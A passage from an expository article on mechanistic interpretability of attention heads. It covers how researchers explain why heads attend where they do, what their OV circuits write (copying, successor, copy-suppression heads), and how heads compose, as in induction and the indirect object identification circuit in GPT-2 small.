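Each matrix $q\,k^{\top}$ contains the product of every query entry with every key entry. Lee and colleagues call the averages of these matrices covariances, although they do not subtract the means first. Anything the positive and negative keys share contributes equally to both averages, so it cancels in their difference, $\Delta C$. The diagonal of $q\,k^{\top}$ sums to the dot product $q\cdot k$, so the diagonal of $\Delta C$ sums to $\sqrt{d}$ times the average gap in attention score between positive and negative keys.

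The last step is a singular value decomposition (SVD), which expresses a matrix as a sum of paired directions, each pair with its own strength. Here, each pair has one direction for queries and one for keys. Lee and colleagues keep as many of the strongest pairs as they need to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size. The number of pairs they keep is the number of dimensions the head uses for the property.

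A model might represent a property with two values as +1 or −1 along one direction in the query and another in the key. The product of the two numbers is +1 for a positive key, whose value matches the query's, and −1 for a negative key, whose value doesn't. These products differ by 2 along a single pair of directions, so the property has one dimension. If the property consisted of three independent numbers of this kind, the decomposition would return three pairs of directions.

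### A test with known answers

Lee and colleagues tried the method on a small retrieval task whose features they had chosen themselves. A single attention head receives 16 vectors, each containing a label and two hidden codes made of several numbers. Another vector, the selector, contains the two codes of one of the 16, encoded differently, but not its label. The head must learn to match the codes across the two encodings, attend to the matching vector and output its label. The trained heads were right 99% of the time in most settings.

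The method recovered the size of each code when the two codes together needed fewer dimensions than the head's queries and keys had. To check that it had also found the right directions, Lee and colleagues swapped the codes in the correct source's key with those in the key of a randomly chosen wrong source. All the attention moved to the wrong source. Swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention.

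The method became less reliable when the codes needed more dimensions than the head had. A head with 8 numbers per query cannot give each of the 12 numbers in two 6-number codes its own direction. It stored the codes in superposition, so components of one interacted with components of the other, and the ranks that Lee and colleagues recovered no longer matched the true ones. Superposition did not always reduce accuracy, probably because, according to Lee and colleagues, softmax favours the highest score so strongly that an imperfect match is often good enough. The small heads still answered correctly 99% of the time with codes made of +1s and −1s, though accuracy fell to about 85% with codes made of continuous numbers.

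A different problem appeared when there was plenty of room. The heads matched each number in a code separately, although the contrast had treated the whole code as one property. The method therefore finds the subspace for a feature as the researcher defines it, but the head may divide that subspace differently.

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They found subspaces for the category of a listed item and for the link between an object and its box. Swapping the corresponding parts of the keys moved much, but not all, of the attention.

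They also measured how much of a score the subspaces explain. If $P$ is the projection of a query onto the directions they found, the score splits exactly into two parts:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(Pq_i)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}+\frac{(q_i-Pq_i)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The second part is the unexplained remainder, which was clearly present in the worked example. It plays the same role as the error terms in QK attribution, but it also contains every property that the researcher didn't contrast. If two subspaces overlap, the result also depends on which one the researcher projects out first, because the overlap is counted as part of that one.

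### Competition between positions

A complete breakdown of one score does not explain the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of the other sources. In the expansion above, every term with the bias $b$ on the key side is the same for all sources, apart from the effects of normalisation and distance, so softmax cancels it. A list of terms sorted by size could therefore begin with one that has no influence on where the head attends.

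When QK attribution is repeated for every source position, the negative terms show which features make the head attend less to a position. However, Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important terms, so they have to look through the lists by hand.

Friedman and colleagues write explicit rules that include some of this competition. They train an SAE on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small and use existing SAEs for its input. For each output feature, they look for pairs of input features where the query feature makes the head attend to the key feature, and the key feature's value then activates the output feature. They call such a pair a skip-gram rule. In one of their examples, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".

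An absence rule describes a key feature that attracts attention but suppresses the output. For example, if "Montreal" appears, "speaks" attends to it more than to other Canadian cities, and "English" becomes less likely. Such rules are hard to find by reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly, because those texts don't contain the suppressing word. One feature in GPT-2 small seems at first to stand for the end of a web address, because it responds to "com" after "://". But "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature.

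To test such cases, Friedman and colleagues took texts that activated a feature and added one to four copies of the distracting word to the start. The feature's average activation fell as the number of copies rose. It is less clear how common absence rules are, because the paper reports them for over a quarter of features in one place and for a majority of skip-gram features in another. Among texts that fit a skip-gram rule, between 5% and 25% also contained the distractor.

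Some features also depend on how often a word occurs. For example, one first-layer feature becomes more active when "games" appears several times. In this case, the head spreads its attention over many source positions, and no single pair of positions explains the increase.

Friedman and colleagues found that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. They tested the rules on the texts that activate a feature most and on texts that don't activate it at all, which leaves out the harder cases in between. The rules also worked less well in later layers. Part of the difficulty may come from assuming that one query feature and one key feature are enough to trigger a rule, since a positive match can coexist with a negative one at the same two positions. The analysis also leaves out the SAE's error.

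### Removing what causes the attention

Another approach is to find the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace of the residual stream such that, if those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended to the source. Franco and Crovella call this the attention-causal communication (ACC) problem in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*.

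They obtain candidate subspaces from the head's weights. An SVD of $A$ turns the score into a sum over paired directions:

$$\sqrt{d}\,s_{ij} = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(x_i^{\top}y_r)\,(z_r^{\top}x_j)$$

Here $y_r$ is a direction at the reading position, $z_r$ is its partner at the source, and $\sigma_r$ is how strongly the head connects them. A head with 64 numbers per query has at most 64 such channels, and usually only a few matter for a given pair of tokens. Since the residual stream is the sum of the earlier components' outputs, we can trace each channel's contribution to particular components.

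To account for the other sources, Franco and Crovella replaced softmax with what they call relative attention, the score of the chosen source minus the average score of all the others. This is linear, so each component's share is easy to compute, but it gives credit to components that barely affect the attention. Suppose there are ten sources. The chosen one has a score of 3, eight have a score of 0 and the last has a score of −5. A component that lowers the last score to −15 raises the relative attention by about 1.1, but the weight on the chosen source stays at 71.5%. A component that raised the chosen source's score from 1.9 to 3 would get the same credit, although it would increase the weight from 45% to 71.5%.

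Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, fix this in an extended version called ACC++. They treat every combination of one earlier component and one channel as a separate candidate. For a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, this gives more than 7,500 candidates. Let $c_{mj}$ be the amount that candidate $m$ adds to the score of source $j$. To measure the candidate's effect on the weight of the chosen source $k$, ACC++ uses a standard attribution method called integrated gradients:

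$$I_m = \int_0^1 \alpha_k(t)\left(c_{mk}-\sum_j \alpha_j(t)\,c_{mj}\right)dt$$

The weights $\alpha_j(t)$ are the attention weights the head would have if all its scores were multiplied by $t$, so the integral runs from uniform attention at $t=0$ to actual attention at $t=1$. A candidate that raises every score equally gets no credit, because the two terms in brackets cancel. The integral also works for a saturated head, where the derivative at the actual scores is close to zero.

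ACC++ then removes candidates in order of credit, recomputing the real softmax each time, until the weight on the chosen source falls below a threshold. The threshold is a rule of thumb, set between 1.5 and 2.5 times the weight uniform attention would give. With 20 available sources and a factor of 2.5, the attention counts as gone once the weight drops below 12.5%. The procedure runs once for the reading position and once for the sources. It may not find the smallest possible set, because it fixes the order of removal at the start.

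ACC++ produces much smaller explanations than the original method. On one standard task, it needed an average of 215 connections to explain the relevant attention in Gemma-2 2B, while the original method needed 7,086. Most of the signals that ACC++ found used a single channel. Removing them changed the model's performance on the task much more than removing random signals did.

That task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) had already identified some of the features that heads in GPT-2 use to pass information to each other in this task. Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to show that one head attends to the right name for different reasons in different sentences.

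The same attention head can do the same job with different pairs of features. In a sentence where Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack gives away a basketball, the recipient, Kelly, is the second of the two names. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair", and another head writes the same feature at "to". The match makes a later head attend from "to" to "Kelly". When the recipient is named first, this match would pick out the wrong name, and the head uses more general features of sentence structure instead. Pythia-160M, another small model, was less sensitive to the order of the names and more sensitive to the wording around them.

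A language model named these features by reading texts that activated each signal and proposing a description. Another automated test checked whether the description fitted those texts better than it fitted random texts. The descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing means only that a description is better than chance, so the labels are weaker evidence than the removal experiments.

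### What each method needs

| Method | Needed in advance | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| QK attribution (Kamath and colleagues) | An SAE for each layer | SAE errors; competition, unless someone inspects the other sources |
| Contrastive covariance (Lee and colleagues) | A chosen property, with many matching and mismatching examples | Properties nobody contrasted; features in superposition |
| ACC++ (Franco and colleagues) | A threshold for the attention weight | Why an MLP layer wrote a signal; the meaning of signals without a good label |
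| Attention rules (Friedman and colleagues) | SAEs for the head's input and output | SAE errors; cases that depend on several feature pairs at once |

ACC++ needs the least preparation and handles competition most directly, so it suits a search for unexpected causes. But its channels come from the head's weights and may not correspond to properties a person would recognise. With contrastive covariance, the researcher knows from the start what the subspace should mean, but can only find what they already suspected.

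The methods also differ in how far their results apply beyond one text. QK attribution and ACC++ explain a head's attention in a particular prompt. Kamath and colleagues name heads after their role in the text they study, and generally expect the same heads to have other roles in other texts. A more general description has to draw on many texts, as contrastive covariance and the attention rules do. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for investigating heads, modelled on earlier tools that show how a feature or neuron activates across the full range of a model's data.

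## What a head writes once it attends

Once the head at "to" has settled on "Omar", its OV circuit determines what it adds to the residual stream there. The circuit is a matrix, so it acts on each feature at the source separately. Leaving aside normalisation, the SAE's constant and its error, source $j$ contributes

$$\alpha_{ij}\sum_f a_f\,(W_O W_V\,u_f)$$

to the output at position $i$. The vector $W_O W_V\,u_f$ is the same in every text. The text determines only how active feature $f$ is and how much attention the source receives. Friedman and colleagues derive their attention rules from a similar expansion.

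The number $u_g^{\top}W_O W_V\,u_f$ measures how much of feature $g$ the head writes for each unit of $f$ at the source. Attention weights can't be negative, so the sign of this number determines whether $f$ strengthens or weakens $g$. A larger attention weight on the source increases this effect but cannot reverse it.

### Copying, transforming and suppressing

Suppose three heads all attend to the word "small". With invented numbers, their OV circuits might do the following:

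| Head | Effect on "say small" | Effect on "say large" |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | +1 | 0 |
| Transforming | 0 | +1 |
| Suppressing | −1 | 0 |

The three attention patterns could be identical, so a picture of where a head attends cannot show which kind of head it is.

Luger and colleagues describe a copying head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps predict line breaks in verse. At the end of "gleam", the head attends to the newline after "dream", because a query feature for the sound at the end of the line matches a key feature for a newline after a similar sound. The OV circuit then copies the newline by reading a feature for "current token is a newline" and writing one for "say newline". Even in this copying head, the feature changes from a fact about the source token to a prediction about the token after "gleam".

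*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) studies what heads write across a whole vocabulary. It multiplies each token's vector after the first MLP layer by a head's OV matrix, then converts the result into scores for every possible next token. A copying head mainly raises the score of the token it reads, while a successor head raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" for "Monday" or "February" for "January". Gould and colleagues call a head a successor head if it ranks the correct next item above the rest of its sequence for more than half of the tokens in a test set of numbers, days, months and letters. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

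In one of these models, Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found features that represent the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32", "February" and "second". Because the OV circuit is fixed, changing such a feature at the source should predictably change what the head writes. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head promoted "eighth".

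When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They worked much less often when the new digit was smaller. For the numbers 20 to 29, about two-thirds of those edits gave a result ten too high. The head is biased towards numbers larger than its input, which the digit features don't explain. The edits also failed for days and letters, so these features describe only part of the map.

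The best-studied suppressing head is head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, which *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it.

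McDougall and colleagues then stripped the head's direct effect on the output down to the part that lowers the score of the token it reads, and kept that part only for the tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly. This reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text, and few heads have been described this completely.

The head's attention depends on what the model is about to predict, so the head also contributes to self-repair. If an experimenter removes an earlier head that copies "love", the prediction of "love" weakens, head 10.7 suppresses it less, and part of the lost score returns. In the IOI task, where the model must name the recipient of a gift, McDougall and colleagues removed the main copying heads and found that head 10.7 and a similar head in the next layer accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later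 heads.

### Head loadings

Several heads may carry a feature's influence from one position to another at the same time. To compare them, Kamath and colleagues compute a head loading for each head between a source feature and a target feature one layer later:

$$\text{head loading} = a_{\text{source}}\;a_{\text{target}}\;\left(u_{\text{target}}^{\top}\,W_O W_V\,u_{\text{source}}\right)\,\alpha_{ij}$$

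The loading is the product of the two feature strengths, the OV match between their directions, and the attention weight. Suppose the strengths are 4 and 3. A head with an OV match of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 4.8. A second head has a better OV match of 0.9 but gives the source only 5% of its attention, so its loading is 0.54. The first head carries about nine times as much of the influence.

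The formula uses the attention weight from the original run, so it captures only the source feature's effect through the value vectors. QK attribution covers any effect the feature has on the attention weights.

#### Why paths multiply

Loadings are hard to compute when the two features are many layers apart. In each layer between them, the influence can pass through any one head or skip the heads by staying in the residual stream. With 32 heads per layer, this gives 33 paths through one layer, 35,937 through three and about $1.5\times10^{15}$ through ten. The influence can also pass through different token positions along the way, which increases the number further. Each path's effect includes the product of all the attention weights and OV matrices along it.

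Kamath and colleagues avoid this by "checkpointing", or describing the model's state in terms of features at every layer. With their residual-stream SAEs, they measure influence only between features in adjacent layers. Each step then passes through at most one head in sequence, although several heads can carry it in parallel. A chain of features across ten layers of 32 heads needs only 320 loadings.

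They also tried placing the checkpoints at the output of each attention layer, using either SAEs or the multitoken transcoders described below, but both accumulated more error from layer to layer. A drawback of residual-stream SAEs is that influence passing through an MLP layer is no longer linear, so the measured influence may hold only for the particular text.

### From "petit" to "grand"

Haiku completes `Le contraire de "petit" est "` (`The opposite of "small" is "`) with "grand" ("big"). Anthropic's earlier tracing method showed that features for "small" led to features for "large" but could not explain the change. The researchers suspected that some heads turn features into their opposites.

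Head loadings showed that a limited group of heads carries the influence from "small" to "large". A head's OV circuit is the same in every sentence, so a head that turned "small" into "large" whenever "small" appeared would hurt the model's predictions in most texts. Something in the context therefore has to control how much these heads attend to "small".

When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "opposite" features on the query side of these heads, the model became much less likely to predict "large" in French and began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The model apparently still had information about smallness at the last position but no longer inverted it. In this prompt, a feature at the reading position therefore helps determine whether a transformation takes place, and the OV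 circuit determines which one.

Pythia-1b, a small open model, also has a head that predicts opposites. According to *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, the largest eigenvalues of this head's OV matrix have negative real parts and almost no imaginary part, so the head writes the content of some directions back with the sign reversed. The post hypothesizes that these reversals produce the antonyms.

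Reversing the sign turns "small" into "large" if the two words lie at opposite ends of one direction. If nothing meaningful lies at the opposite end, the same operation only makes the original word less likely. Similar matrices can therefore transform a word or suppress it, depending on how the model represents the words.

### Looking for units other than heads

Head loadings assign influence to whole heads, but a behaviour may involve only part of a head, or parts of several. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, train an SAE on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. They take each head's output before multiplying by $W_O$ and join these vectors end to end. Each feature direction $d$ that the SAE learns therefore has a separate block of numbers $d_k$ for each head $k$, and the length of the block estimates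 how much the head contributes:

$$\text{share of head } k = \frac{\lVert d_k\rVert}{\sum_m \lVert d_m\rVert}$$

One feature found in a small model activates when "board" should come next because it followed the same word earlier, such as on "black" when "blackboard" has already appeared. Other features activate inside a question, or on a number when the next token should be one higher. In GPT-2 Small, about 80% of a sample of features were judged interpretable.

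An attention-output SAE is applied after attention has combined information from the source positions. Multitoken transcoders (MTCs), which Jermyn and colleagues developed at Anthropic, also describe the source side. Each MTC unit detects a feature at a source position, moves its strength to later positions using a fixed mix of the attention patterns of the layer's heads, and writes a direction there. With an attention-output SAE, by contrast, the heads' contributions to a feature vary from text to text.

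Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 units on an 18-layer model. One unit attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Others attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single softmax head can do. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that these units might detect changes between neighbouring tokens, much as an edge detector does in an image. An MTC cannot explain why the original heads attend where they do, because it reuses their attention patterns.

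Units of this kind can also be too small to capture a whole behaviour. Each unit writes a single direction, but a successor head writes a different direction for each item in a sequence. Luger and colleagues point out that such methods split succession or copying into many learned features that might be better understood as one behaviour. Jermyn and colleagues saw a copying behaviour appear as a cluster of units with nearly the same mix of heads. They looked for a division between narrow behaviours with one direction and broad ones with many, but found clusters of every size in between.

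### Heads with several behaviours

For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten SAE features with the largest share from that head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. This estimate depends on their judgement of which features are related, and on the SAE not splitting one behaviour into features that look unrelated.

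They checked one case without the SAE. Some of head 10.2's features copied digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and others completed web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". They wrote test texts for each task and removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

The successor head in Pythia-1.4B has several behaviours too. On a random sample of text, Gould and colleagues attributed 38% of its benefit to predicting the next item in a sequence. It also completed acronyms, promoted larger numbers that were not the immediate successor, and occasionally copied. About 29% of its benefit fitted none of these four descriptions. Tests limited to days and months would have shown only the sequence prediction.

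Luger and colleagues give an unusually clear example from an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had described the head as measuring line width, which it does by attending from one newline to the previous one. Two other behaviours appeared when Luger and colleagues looked at a wide range of text:

- In a long word that the tokenizer has split, the head attends from a later piece to an earlier one, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
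- In a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", it attends from "776" to "1".

Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs that produced its largest outputs, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vectors varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. This suggests that the head distinguishes between the behaviours, although the researchers treat the analysis as a source of hypotheses, not a test. They have not run a stronger test, which would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and show that together these reproduce the original head.

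When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. QK attribution on individual examples suggests that it should respond to every year from 1000 to 1999, because it pairs a query feature for the three-digit ending with a key feature for "1". A feature pair that correctly explains attention in 1776 can therefore give the wrong prediction for 1999.

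A head can support several behaviours because it can write in many directions. If the line-width head writes each result in its own direction, later components can read the result they need from this head alone. A single MLP neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to unrelated things, later components need input from other neurons to determine which is present.

### Behaviours that several heads share

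Attention superposition is the idea that a layer holds more attention behaviours than it has heads, with single behaviours spread over several heads. In an invented example, one head divides its attention equally between sources P and Q and writes feature $g$ for both. A second head gives half its attention to Q and half to a sink with a value of zero, and writes the negative of $g$ for Q. The two contributions from Q cancel, so the layer carries the feature only from P, although neither head does this alone.

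Jermyn and colleagues looked for signs of attention superposition by training MTCs in which each unit could use only one head. These MTCs usually needed two to four times as many active units as ordinary ones to reach the same accuracy, and their units more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. However, a unit that can use two heads will also have an advantage over a unit that can use one if the two heads do the same job in parallel.

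*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, a method that replaces an attention layer with a much larger set of simpler heads. In Pythia-160M, it replaces the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which only 64 are active at any token. Each new head writes a single direction. Unlike an MTC, Lorsa learns its own attention patterns. About 25% of the new heads corresponded to a combination of several original ones. For example, one that predicts "you" by induction drew almost equally on two heads in the same layer.

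Lorsa heads can also share a task. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three of them carry information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, so the heads identify the number only in combination.

In 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several heads are viewed together. The "you" case does not meet this standard, because both original heads perform induction and each makes sense by itself. There is good evidence that several heads contribute to one behaviour, but it is less certain that the behaviour is hard to interpret in each head alone.

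### Whether "router" describes a head

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small selects its source very precisely but writes the reverse of what it reads, so its attention pattern alone would wrongly suggest that it is a router. Researchers also need to check each candidate head's OV match for the features in question, since a head may copy some features and transform others.

Because a head can behave in several ways, the label "router" applies only to the kinds of text that researchers have tested. Zou and colleagues identified their router heads on one kind of task, and those heads may do unrelated things on others. If attention superposition is common, the label may not apply to individual heads at all. Forcing one head in a group to attend elsewhere would then redirect only part of the content, so that head could look like a weak router even if the group as a whole is a strong one. Lorsa heads might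 be better candidates for the label, but groups of them share the same queries and keys, so the heads in a group cannot yet attend to different positions independently.

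## How one head's output redirects a later head

Earlier heads often supply the features that a later head matches on. In the Aunt Sally example, one group of heads marked the name as following "Aunt", and later heads then searched for an aunt's name. Elhage and colleagues use the term composition for cases where one head's output becomes part of a later head's input. A feature change at one position can therefore redirect a head that reads nothing from that position.

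### Query, key and value composition

Split the residual stream at the reading position into $o_i$, which an earlier head wrote, and $r_i$, which is everything else. Do the same at the source, so that $x_i = r_i + o_i$ and $x_j = r_j + o_j$. With $A$ again standing for $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, the later head's attention score becomes

$$\sqrt{d}\,s_{ij} = r_i^{\top}A\,r_j \;+\; \underbrace{o_i^{\top}A\,r_j}_{\text{query composition}} \;+\; \underbrace{r_i^{\top}A\,o_j}_{\text{key composition}} \;+\; \underbrace{o_i^{\top}A\,o_j}_{\text{both}}$$

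An earlier head can redirect a later head through query composition or key composition. In query composition, the earlier head writes at the reading position and changes the later head's query there, which can change the scores of all sources. In key composition, the earlier head writes at a source position and changes that source's score.

In value composition, the earlier head changes what the later head copies and leaves its attention weights unchanged. The earlier head writes $o_j$ at source position $j$, and the later head adds $\alpha_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,o_j$ at the reading position $i$. In the kite example, one head might copy "Omar" to the first "kite", and a later head at "to" might copy the name from there. If the first head gives "Omar" a weight of 0.8 and the second gives "kite" a weight of 0.5, the pair acts like a single head that attends from "to" to "Omar" with a weight of 0.4.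 Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head.

### Induction

The standard example of key composition is induction, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Quill" and later says "Marta" again. If each name is one token, the model can predict "Quill" in three steps:

1. At "Quill", a previous-token head attends to the word before it and writes a feature for "the previous token was Marta".
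2. At the second "Marta", an induction head in a later layer has a query for "the current token is Marta". This matches the feature at "Quill", so the head attends there.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Quill", which makes that word more likely to come next.

If the previous-token head has the OV matrix $M$ and attends only to the preceding position, then $o_j = M x_{j-1}$ and the key-composition term is $r_i^{\top}A M\,x_{j-1}$. The product $AM$ compares the reading position with the token before the source. The residual stream at "Quill" holds information about both "Quill" and the word before it. The induction head's QK circuit uses the information about the preceding word, and its OV circuit uses the information about "Quill". Changing the first "Marta" to "Pedro" would make the induction head attend less to "Quill", even though "Quill" is unchanged.

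Olsson and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that "induction head" began as a loose name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They argue that, besides repeating text, these heads play a major part in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a direct test in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which had to learn synthetic token sequences from the input alone. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models' performance fell to chance. The largest model did much worse, but still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little or no effect. Because the sequences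 were artificial, this is weaker evidence about ordinary text.

Induction heads also have a fairly simple structure. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training moves its weights only within a 19-dimensional subspace, and found that three of these dimensions account for how the induction head emerges. The time the head takes to appear during training grows with the square of the input length.

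#### Fuzzy induction

The match can also be between different words. The verse head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which attends from the end of "gleam" to the newline after "dream", matches on sound. A newline has no sound, so an earlier component must have moved information about "dream" to it. Luger and colleagues call this kind of matching fuzzy induction. Only the QK circuit is fuzzy, and once the head has selected a source, it copies as a literal induction head would.

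Other heads in the same model match a word with its translation or its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Induction heads in early layers mostly match identical tokens, while those that make fuzzier matches appear in the middle layers. A common test for induction heads measures how strongly a head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. This test misses fuzzy matches, so it undercounts induction heads.

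### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the first detailed account of heads redirecting one another in a model trained on ordinary text. They studied the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". The model gave the recipient's name a higher score than the subject's in 99.3% of more than 100,000 such sentences. The logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

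The researchers worked backwards from the prediction with path patching, a form of activation patching that restricts where a replacement takes effect. They took one head's output from a run with three unrelated names and let it reach only a chosen later component, without passing through other heads on the way. If the logit difference fell, the model was using that connection. They found a chain of heads:

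| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Where their output is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | "to" | Second "John" | Queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | The prediction |

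The chain uses all three kinds of composition. Three name mover heads perform its last step, and on average they gave the recipient's name 59% of their attention. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues applied their OV matrices to a range of names. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The name movers would copy "John" just as readily, so the correct answer depends on the S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject"). These four heads write their output at "to", where it enters the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched these connections, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

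Inhibition is enough to select "Mary" because the softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so lowering the score for "John" raises the weight on "Mary". Suppose a name mover head would otherwise split its attention equally between the two names. If the S-inhibition heads lower the score for "John" by 2, the weight on "Mary" rises from 50% to 88%, even though the score for "Mary" hasn't changed.

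The S-inhibition heads write two signals at "to", one for the name to avoid and one for that name's position. The position signal has the larger effect. The S-inhibition heads read it from the second "John", where the duplicate-token and induction heads have recorded the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the output of those earlier heads with their output on sentences with a different position signal. This lowered the logit difference, with at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. These earlier heads and the S-inhibition heads therefore mostly pass on a name's position, and only the name movers retrieve the name that the model predicts.

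#### How complete the circuit is

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, including eight backups and two that work against the right answer. One of these two opposing heads is the copy-suppression head, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero). The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when every other head's output was replaced by an average.

If the model relies on this circuit to detect a repeated name, repeating the recipient should make it fail more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and GPT-2 small then ranked the subject above the recipient 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating the subject instead lowered the rate from 0.7% to 0.4%. They note that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

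A harder test compared the circuit with the whole model after removing the same heads from both. For some sets of heads, their logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, so the model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The study also provides little information about the MLP layers. Removing a single MLP layer usually did little harm, but removing all those after the first layer made the model fail.

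### Narrow channels between heads

S-inhibition heads and name movers are often a layer or more apart, and many other components write to the same residual stream. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked in the weights for the directions that these heads use to communicate. They began with a composition score from Elhage and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1,W_2)=\frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_1\rVert_F\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F}$$

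Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For query composition, $W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix, $W_2$ is the later head's QK matrix, and their product applies $W_1$ first. The score should be high if the later head responds to the directions the earlier head writes to.

In GPT-2 small, heads known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs. If two heads communicate through only one of the 64 directions available to each, the other 63 can hide its effect on the score. Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split the earlier head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which writes in a single direction. One part of S-inhibition head 8.6 then scored five standard deviations above the average with name mover head 9.9.

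The name mover attends more to the recipient than to the first mention of the subject. Removing the highest-scoring part of a single S-inhibition head generally reduced this difference in attention by 7–14%, though one of the four heads had little effect on its own.

Merullo and colleagues then replaced an S-inhibition head's output with a multiple of its one important direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether the name mover avoided the first or the second name, regardless of what the names were. The replacement bypassed the S-inhibition head's own attention, so setting this one number at "to" was enough to redirect the name mover. When they patched these directions between closely matched sentences, the average logit difference fell by 97.5%, which nearly cancelled the model's average preference, but the model's answer switched in only 35% of cases.

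The duplicate-token head 3.0 passes information to the S-inhibition heads along two directions. The researchers also tested key composition between previous-token and induction heads, but found no comparably narrow channel.

#### When the channel runs out of room

In ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads were most active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating something. Merullo and colleagues tested them on a shopping task. The text lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. Using three directions from these heads, they could steer a name mover to an object by its place in the list. Each object had its own region of this three-dimensional space, but at around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and broke up.

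Setting the three values to a suitable region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly the model's accuracy with four objects and no intervention. The model therefore fails partly because it doesn't produce the right signal. However, the intervention used the position of the correct answer, which the model normally has to compute.

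#### How the model identifies a position

A pointer to "the first name" could refer to a place in the sentence or to a place in the phrase "Mary and John". Kissane and colleagues examined the circuit with their attention-output SAEs and found features that record whether the repeated name came before or after "and". This favours the second reading and fits the "second item in a parallel pair" feature that Franco and colleagues found in sentences where the recipient comes second.

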